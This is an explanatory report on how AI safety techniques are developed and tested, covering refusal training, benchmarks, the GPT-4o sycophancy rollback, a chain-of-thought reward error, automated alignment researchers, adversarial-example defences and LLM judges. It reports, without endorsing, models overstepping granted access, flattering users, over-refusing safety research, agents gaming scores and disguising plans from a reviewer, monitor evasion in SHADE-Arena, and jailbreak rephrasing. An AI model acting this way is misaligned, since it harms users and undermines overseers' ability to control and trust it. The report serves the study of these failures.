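# Can AI safety techniques developed by trial and error be trusted? A comparison with verified engineering

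## What do informal iteration and verified engineering mean?

An AI safety technique is a measure developers take to stop an AI system from causing harm. Examples include training that changes how the system behaves, filters that block certain inputs, and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what the system can reach. Developers find most safety techniques by informal iteration. They try variants, measure the results and keep what scores well, without a specification or a theory that predicts the outcome.

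Verified engineering means stating a requirement first, then showing that the product meets it before anyone uses it, whether by proof, by a prescribed process or by documented evidence. Engineers develop aircraft software, reactors and certain operating systems this way. The method depends on a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do.

### How developers train a language model

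A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, possibly trillions of them, which an algorithm sets instead of a programmer. During pre-training, the algorithm runs the network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to reduce its prediction error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it has no settled tendency to answer a question helpfully or to decline one.

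Fine-tuning trains that base model further on a smaller, chosen body of material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, developers often train a second model to predict those ratings, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to favour answers that rate highly. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic check can replace the human rating. A program can seldom check as reliably whether an answer would help someone do harm, so safety training relies on human ratings or on models that imitate them.

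According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between this kind of training and testing until the results show that the model meets the desired specifications. "Specifications" has a looser meaning here than in verified engineering. The evidence that the model meets them consists of test results, and nobody deduces from the training method that the model will pass.

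### Teaching a model to refuse

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a standard safeguard against misuse, and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives it as an example. For example, a developer might want a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon but still explain to a student how vaccines work.

Under informal iteration, the team collects a few thousand dangerous requests, pairs each with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on them. It then runs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. The benchmark might measure the share the model refuses of 1,000 dangerous requests and of 1,000 harmless ones, which are included to catch a model that refuses everything. Suppose the first version refuses 91% of the dangerous requests and 20% of the harmless ones. The team changes the mix of examples, adds a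 round of RLHF and tests again. The new version refuses 98% and 4%, so the team keeps it, although nobody could have calculated those figures from the change in the training data.

By now the benchmark has helped shape the technique, because the team kept whatever did well on it. A held-out test, which played no part in developing or choosing the technique, gives a fairer measure. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) sets two conditions for a good benchmark score to indicate wider competence. The model must not have trained on the test data, which is hard to rule out when training sets include much of the internet. It must also have learned the intended concept rather than a feature that happens to accompany it. Nguyen's example is an image classifier that recognises cows far more readily on grass than on a beach.

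A refusal technique can go wrong in the same way. The model may have learned to respond to alarming vocabulary, in which case a blandly worded version of the same request will get through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A held-out test written by the same people and in the same style as the training examples would probably miss this weakness.

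An adaptive test is more likely than a benchmark to find a technique's flaws, because its designer knows the technique and is trying to make it fail. Red teaming is a broader practice, which a 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It is adaptive when testers study a model's refusal training and change their approach after each failure. Working through a prepared list of known tricks is closer to running a benchmark.

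### What verified engineering would ask of the same technique

A verified-engineering team would have to answer some awkward questions before it trained anything. What counts as a dangerous request? Does the requirement cover every text the model can accept, in any language and with any image attached? Is an apology followed by the requested instructions a refusal? In what share of uses is failure tolerable?

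The team would gather evidence only after that. The most demanding kind is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a mathematical description of a system meets its specification. Other kinds include records of a prescribed development process and the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

All of this evidence is about verification, which establishes that the system matches its specification. Validation checks that the specification captures what people need in the real world. A team can succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose a specification forbids any output that contains one of 500 listed names of dangerous agents. A few lines of ordinary software can enforce that rule, and it is feasible to prove that they do. But the specification fails validation, because the verified software will block a history of smallpox and allow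 laboratory instructions that refer only to "the sample".

A requirement such as "never give meaningful help to someone planning mass murder" is much closer to what people want. But whether an answer violates it depends on who is asking and what that person already knows, and no one knows how to express that as a mathematical condition. Nguyen describes formal methods as either difficult to scale to modern neural networks or generally confined to settings where someone can state precisely what correct behaviour is. Both limits apply to verifying that a model refuses such requests.

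Informal iteration also faces the validation problem, because a benchmark is in effect a specification by example. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) observes that the field's usual standards may not require researchers to show that a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. For example, a team can raise its refusal score to 99% on 1,000 requests that no real attacker would type.

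### Four claims in "the technique works"

The developer's claim that the refusal training works could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. Let *x* be an input and *f*(*x*) the probability that the model gives forbidden help in response. We use a probability because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

The weakest reading is that the technique works on average, meaning that the mean of *f*(*x*) is below some limit across the dangerous requests that the test represents. A benchmark can support this claim if its cases resemble a random sample of those requests. Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when the volume of use is high. At a rate of 0.1%, a million dangerous requests would lead to 1,000 failures.

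A developer might instead mean that the technique works in the worst case, so that *f*(*x*) = 0 for every input in a stated set. One counterexample refutes this claim. Tests cannot establish it unless they cover the whole set, which is usually enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible inputs of just 100 fragments. A proof could cover them all at once, but someone would first have to find one.

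Another claim is that the technique works after a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which people use it. Developers may have tested short questions in English, while users may hold long conversations in Swahili or connect the model to a web browser. A low average in testing does not guarantee a low average in use, because users may give the model many inputs that the test never sampled. The developer may also fail to notice the change. Nguyen points out that there is no reliable general method for telling when an input lies outside what the training data covered.

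Finally, the developer may mean that the technique works against someone trying to defeat it. The attacker picks *x* because *f*(*x*) is likely to be high, looks at the response and tries again. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%, and an attacker who learns from failures will usually do better. So the claim is incomplete unless the developer specifies what the attacker knows and how much effort the attacker can put in.

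Evidence for one of these claims can look like evidence against another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. This refutes any worst-case claim for those safeguards, but calculating their average failure rate would also require the number of attempts. The same document reports that developers have significantly increased the effort an attack requires, which is progress against an opponent even though the worst case remains bad.

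The implications between these claims run mostly in one direction. If *f*(*x*) were zero for every input the system could receive, the technique would also work on average, after any shift in the inputs, and against any attacker who can only supply inputs. A worst-case guarantee over a narrower set, such as small changes of wording to known requests, doesn't ensure this, because attackers can use inputs outside the set. Good average performance implies none of the other claims. Informal iteration mainly produces evidence about average performance, because benchmark scores are averages. Formal verification targets the worst case over the inputs its specification covers.

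### The dispute over alchemy

The comparison between trial and error and more principled engineering became a public argument in machine learning in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google was accepting an award at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) for an older paper written with Ben Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made real discoveries by trial and error, and Rahimi complained that his field had come to rely on tricks that worked for reasons few people understood. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a response by a cryptography teacher, compared machine learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave cryptography theoretical foundations.

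Facebook's Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering artifacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He added that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked in many situations, because no theorem guaranteed that training would converge on a good solution. LeCun likened the field's preference for methods it could prove things about to searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

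The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that he and Rahimi had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, and that by rigour they meant mainly better experiments and only secondarily mathematical theory. They objected to treating "trying things until they work" as the whole of the experimental method. One of their examples was that changing the order in which a computer adds numbers could drastically change the result of training. (They conceded that another example, involving a change in rounding, had turned out to be an ordinary software bug.) They did not ask anyone to slow down, and LeCun agreed that the field needed to understand its methods better. The two sides still disagreed about how far to trust a method that works before anyone understands why it does.

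History gives LeCun a good deal of support on how things get invented. But he does not discuss in his reply how safe the steam engine was before thermodynamics, which is the kind of question people need to ask about a safety technique. Rahimi and his collaborators developed their argument further in an April 2018 paper. According to Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, the paper documented cases of the problem and proposed remedies.

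### A range, not a choice

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides rigour into three parts. Conceptual rigour is clarity about terms, epistemic rigour is the standard for establishing scientific knowledge, and operational rigour is the ability to build systems that perform reliably. In aeronautics, operational rigour rests on well-understood theory. In AI, he argues, it "substitutes for" prior understanding, because developers measure how systems behave when they cannot predict it. This approach has worked well for improving capabilities, and Nguyen expects that to continue. He thinks it is inadequate for preventing catastrophic harm, which requires knowing whether a system will keep to its intended objectives outside its training conditions.

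His account also shows why a strict division between informal iteration and verified engineering would mislead, since most real engineering falls somewhere between the two. Medicine achieves reliable results with incomplete knowledge of mechanisms. AI developers have some theory with predictive power. Scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating a network's error to its size, data and computing power, let them estimate the final error of a large training run before paying for it, although they don't predict what the model will refuse. Aircraft engineers also fly prototypes and revise their requirements when a test flight surprises them.

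A single product can occupy several points on that range. Developers commonly practise defence in depth, using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. For example, a second safeguard might screen each of the refusal-trained model's answers before the user sees it. Ordinary software would send every answer through the screen, so engineers could specify that property and perhaps prove it. But if the screen is itself a neural network, they would mostly have to find out by testing whether it recognises dangerous answers.

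## How are AI safety techniques developed today?

Work on a safety technique usually starts when someone notices a model doing something wrong. Developers write training data or an automatic grader to correct the behaviour, train the model, run evaluations, release the new version and watch how it behaves. When they notice another failure, they repeat the process.

### The development loop

The first report of a failure may come from a user, an employee, a red team or an automated monitor. Someone at the company then decides whether the behaviour counts as a failure. At this point, the record can be as little as one transcript with a note on what is wrong with it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes an internal pilot of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. The model sometimes took more access to a computer system than its task allowed, or did damage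 while working around an obstacle. The most worrying cases came up in complex internal work, not in Anthropic's evaluations.

Next, developers turn the failure into something a training algorithm can use. They may write examples of good behaviour for supervised fine-tuning, or build a reinforcement-learning environment, which is a simulated task with a grader that scores what the model does. The people who write the examples or the grader decide what counts as good, and they record those decisions in a dataset, code or instructions to a grading model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built several environments that tempted the model to overstep and penalised it for doing so. Some of these environments began after the misbehaviour had happened, to teach the model to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse.

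People do not judge most individual answers during training. When OpenAI updates ChatGPT, it scores each response with several reward signals, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Staff choose the signals and their weights.

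Training logs record far more attempts than anyone could read, so Anthropic uses an automated monitor to scan them for reward hacks. These are ways of earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. When Anthropic tested a key part of this monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, that part flagged about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alert.

The developer then evaluates the trained model. At OpenAI in spring 2025, staff ran a new model on benchmarks, which the company calls offline evaluations, and in-house experts talked to it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Finally, an A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model. Benchmark scores, expert judgments and user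 responses all counted as evidence, and they could disagree.

Someone at the company weighs that evidence and decides whether to release the model. For a big launch, OpenAI publishes a system card, a document describing its safety testing, while a smaller update might get only brief release notes. After release, staff monitor usage and feedback, and anything they notice can start the process again.

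Anthropic tries to keep the test it uses to choose a fix separate from the fix's training data and from the monitors and audits that found the failure, because choosing fixes with the monitors and audits would make them less reliable. It builds a small test that recreates the failure, tries out fixes against that test, and takes the training data from a different source. Anthropic acknowledges that the separation is incomplete, because staff act on what the monitors and audits find, so the findings still influence training indirectly.

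Some of this work is closer to diagnosis than to trial and error. When a Claude model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic showed that stylistic features of the requests caused the refusals. It then corrected an imbalance between existing datasets, without training the model on any AI safety research requests. But the company has chosen not to fix some problems, such as models that act as whistleblowers, because it has not done the analysis that a principled fix would need.

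### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI followed every step of its process before releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but had to withdraw it within days. The sycophantic update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported users' delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two post-mortems.

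The update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

This can happen even if neither signal's scores change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has 10%, the honest answer wins by 0.22 (0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5). If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.02, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI did not give the real weights in its post-mortems. It called its diagnosis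 an early assessment and did not report testing the effect of removing each change separately, so the exact contribution of the thumbs-up signal is unknown.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in the deployment process measured sycophancy.

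OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call".

The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test that checked the new model against this requirement. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model while they were using it. Thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the measures in the A/B test, so the change that caused the problem was likely to score well in the test. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

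The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring caught the problem in this case, but only after the model had reached the public.

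OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It now requires explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch, and hallucination, deception, reliability and personality can all be reasons to block one. It committed to blocking a launch on qualitative evidence even when the A/B tests look good, which gives its experts more power to overrule measurements. It also began adding evaluations for sycophancy, the failure it had missed, to the deployment process. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

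### Mistakes inside the training process

A misjudged reward can take months to trace, as a harmless episode a year later shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff had no falling evaluation score to help them find the cause, and months passed before they noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

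OpenAI then compared pairs of training outputs for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had also spread to conversations where users had not selected that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. These mentions were harmless, but training could reward and spread a harmful habit in the same way, and that habit might be harder to spot than an unusual word.

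Anthropic disclosed a more serious mistake in its update on Mythos Preview. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic tries not to let its reward signals depend on this reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it whatever it goes on to do. People who read the reasoning for warning signs would then learn less from it. A technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, which came from operating graphical interfaces, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

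Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the final model, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, one test of that ability, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error may not have contributed to this increase, since the new model was also more capable in general. Anthropic judged that this error and others in its development process posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of capability, but conceded that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

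*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind. An earlier error had exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, 100 random episodes will include at least one faulty one more than 99.9% of the time. At 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, so the smaller error would have needed a different check. Among other checks, Redwood proposes altering the chain of thought, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the reward changes.

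Redwood Research says it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic, and notes that Anthropic did not rely much on chains of thought when it assessed the model's risks. The error differed from sycophancy because "the reward code never receives the chain of thought" is a precise requirement that developers could specify and enforce in ordinary software.

### Handing the loop to AI agents

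Much of the loop is repetitive, and researchers have begun to give it to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an early version. A person supplies one example of unsafe behaviour. The agent guesses what kind of request triggers it, generates similar requests and harmless counterparts, and fine-tunes the target model repeatedly, choosing new settings after each result. A shared log records the guesses, how the data was split, and the training runs.

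A3 reduced sycophancy in Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open model, to 5.3% on test cases that differed from the agent's training cases. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, the rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the second result is a good reason not to treat 5.3% as the model's general rate of sycophancy. On Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, A3 cut the failure rate by only a little over 2%. That model tended to lose its general abilities during fine-tuning, so the agent devoted 85% of the training budget to ordinary material to preserve them.

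Later in the year, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents devise the training method as well as the data. They studied ten failures separately, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusal training). They tried to improve small models with roughly two to seven billion weights.

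For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the research literature and a shared leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper. The system froze this paper before there were any results, so the agent could not rewrite its explanation to fit the score. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent then started again.

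The agents tried to close the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score of 1. On a benchmark *b*, the fraction closed is

(score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b).

If the original model scores 0.4 and the trained model scores 0.85, the method has closed 0.45 of a gap of 0.6, or 75%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents maximised the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed, which penalises methods that work on only some benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

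On the benchmarks that the agents were optimising, their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues then ran three further checks:

- **A held-out benchmark.** The agents never saw this benchmark. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on it for all ten failures.
- **Simulated audits.** A tool called Petri put the models through adversarial conversations of up to five turns. The chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and length of conversation.
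- **Larger models.** The researchers applied the chosen methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original targets, and the gains persisted.

The audits are the cleanest evidence of the three, because the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to put through the other two checks. When the researchers let the agents optimise a single benchmark, the resulting methods did not generalise. Informal iteration can evidently produce improvements that extend beyond its own tests, at least for these failures and these small models, but much depends on how varied the tests are.

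### The comparison with human researchers

In Anthropic's summary of the work, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average across several runs, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. But the 85% comes from the best method in each run, after some 150 attempts, and picking the best of many noisy scores biases the figure upwards. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a result. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal. That proposal must therefore have closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap, depending on whether "20%" means 20 percentage points or a fifth, which makes the difference between the agents and the researchers look much smaller.

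In total, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results. Chen and colleagues see these findings as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat the findings as a direct comparison between people and machines. Cost also favours this division, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 paid to people.

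A monitor flagged suspected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts involved training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and eight involved disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewer, with some attempts falling into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

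The monitor that found these cases was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and it may have missed others. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its chain of thought. That argument is weaker for any model whose training rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, which may have happened to earlier Claude models because of the reward-code error.

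The researchers also ran an early test on a much more capable model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the model scored 65% on a safety measure based on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. In this test Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score directly, so the audits no longer served as an independent test, which makes the result less impressive.

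*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a post by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, describes the same experiments and has an almost identical abstract. Neither introduction explains why the titles differ. The paper's title, which includes "well-characterized", is more accurate because the study covers only failures that benchmarks or auditing tools can already measure. The paper is also more cautious than the post in places. In the post, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the paper refers to evaluations that people have specified in advance.

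Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods might have harmed abilities they did not measure, and that they did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so an automated researcher has nothing to optimise. OpenAI had roughly this problem with sycophancy in April 2025. Researchers elsewhere had already published ways to measure it, but an agent working from OpenAI's own launch evaluations would have had no sycophancy score to improve.

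## How well have these techniques held up when others tested them?

Most of the results in the previous section came from the people who developed the techniques. Techniques have a harder time doing well when outsiders try to break them or repeat the measurements on fresh data. The longest record of this re-testing comes from computer vision, where researchers have worked for more than a decade on defending image classifiers against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it.

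### Two rounds of re-testing

A defence holds on an image if the classifier labels the image correctly under every permitted change to it. A common rule lets each colour value change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 8 steps out of 256. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the defence holds, so it averages the worst-case results across images.

Testers can't try every δ, so they search for a harmful change and count the image as safe if they find none. A weak search can miss harmful changes, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. Adding a better search can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

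*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences would hold even against someone who knew everything about the network. The re-test left out two papers that offered mathematical guarantees, which are a separate approach. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence on a dataset its developers had used, under the developers' own limit on δ. Six of the nine failed completely and one failed partly. In one case, robust accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

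A standard test searches for small changes to an image that cause the classifier to mislabel it. It follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the classifier's error fastest. The seven defences that failed all made the gradient non-existent, random or numerically useless, so the search stalled. The developers took this as a sign of robustness, although the harmful changes still existed.

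Some of the original papers contained clues that this had happened. The developers of a defence called thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but only 67% against one with less knowledge. Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, so the first test must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%. Another team had dismissed a stronger test of its defence as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran a test of that kind, and the accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

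Developers responded by testing more carefully. Almost none used adaptive tests in 2017, but about a third did by 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether this had produced better defences. They picked thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below what the developers had claimed. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the new tests worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

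Tramèr and colleagues defeated the thirteen defences with existing tools. Many developers had reused an adaptive test that defeated an earlier defence, without redesigning it for their own. Others had searched for harmful changes by maximising a quantity that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect search could have missed them. The tests that worked were usually simpler than those in the original papers, but no single test would have defeated all thirteen defences.

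Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. This may no longer be true now that AI agents can carry out research of the kind described in the previous section, but it was true of the fixed procedures developers used at the time.

Neither group re-tested a random sample, so "thirteen out of thirteen" does not mean that every published defence fails. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that reviewers had accepted and that illustrated distinct ideas, and they reported on every one they initially selected. They claimed that the evidence for the underlying techniques was inadequate, not that the techniques were worthless.

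### What lasted

Of the nine defences from 2018, the two that kept their claims both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, on the training images. Adversarial training instead looks for

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over permitted δ of loss(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ].

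The inner maximum is the worst permitted change to one image, and each training step approximates it with a search. Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47% for this method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, under the 0.031 limit. This result was consistent with its developers' claim. Still, the best of the nine defences failed on about half of the images, while an undefended network labels about 95% of the unaltered images correctly. The only other defence whose claim held up was a variant that claimed much less, about 16% robust accuracy under a limit half as large.

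Adding a second defence to adversarial training sometimes made models less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had only 30% robust accuracy in the re-test, well below adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found other combinations with the same problem. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist only the changes that the training search finds, so if the second defence weakens that search, the model trains on weaker attacks. Developers who practise defence in depth therefore need to test the whole combination.

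Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that runs the same automatic tests on every model so that claims can be compared. They report evaluating more than 120 models. They also invited outsiders to submit adaptive tests, because developers might otherwise tune their defences to the fixed set.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the field and reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests. However, it works less well as models grow, does not protect against kinds of change it was not designed for, and reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The review concludes that no current defence combines satisfactory scale, guarantees and practical robustness.

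### Judging whether a language model has failed

*The Attacker Moves Second* found that stronger adaptive tests also defeat published defences of language models, both those against jailbreaks and those against hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads. The paper is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Such failures are harder to measure in language models than in image classifiers. Researchers can check a classifier's label against the correct one, but someone has to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful. Human reviewers are expensive, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, make that decision.

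In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found errors at every stage of the evaluation process. Commonly used test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some evaluations use as few as 40. If a model fails on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 42% to 58%. The failure rates of two models tested on separate sets of that size would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Few papers report this uncertainty.

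Small technical choices also affect test results. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated test on the same small model several times, varying details such as formatting and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable set-ups, and dropped to 47% without a system prompt. They also compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular testing methods and up to 24% for particular models. Someone comparing two defences could easily mistake such differences for progress.

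*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' decisions with those of humans. The researchers ran five kinds of test on four openly available models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and collected human labels for 6,642 of the answers. The labellers scored each answer from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then balanced the data so that half the answers were harmful and random guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher, and the paper reports it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

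It is easy to read too much into this result, because the human labellers saw only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. The researchers limited the labelling to save money, since most answers in such tests are plain refusals. As an invented example, suppose a test produces 950 plain refusals and 50 doubtful answers, and a judge gets every refusal right but only 27 of the doubtful answers. Its overall accuracy is 97.7%, which would look excellent in a validation study. But every answer it reports as harmful comes from the 50 doubtful ones, on which it is barely better than chance. Earlier studies may have found high agreement between judges and people for this reason.

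By the researchers' counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the researchers print the percentages the other way round. If the counts are right, the fifth judge was wrong about nearly four in five of the answers it flagged. Such errors make a defence look worse than it is, so the researchers multiply a test's reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. The correction does not account for harmful answers that the fifth judge may have passed as safe, because nobody labelled the answers it passed.

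Judges can err in a defence's favour as well. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) studied eleven models that compared answers for safety, and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. A developer who trains a model to apologise might therefore see its safety score rise without any change in what it reveals. Larger judges were not consistently more resistant. Combining several judges helped somewhat, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to such wording. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with people.

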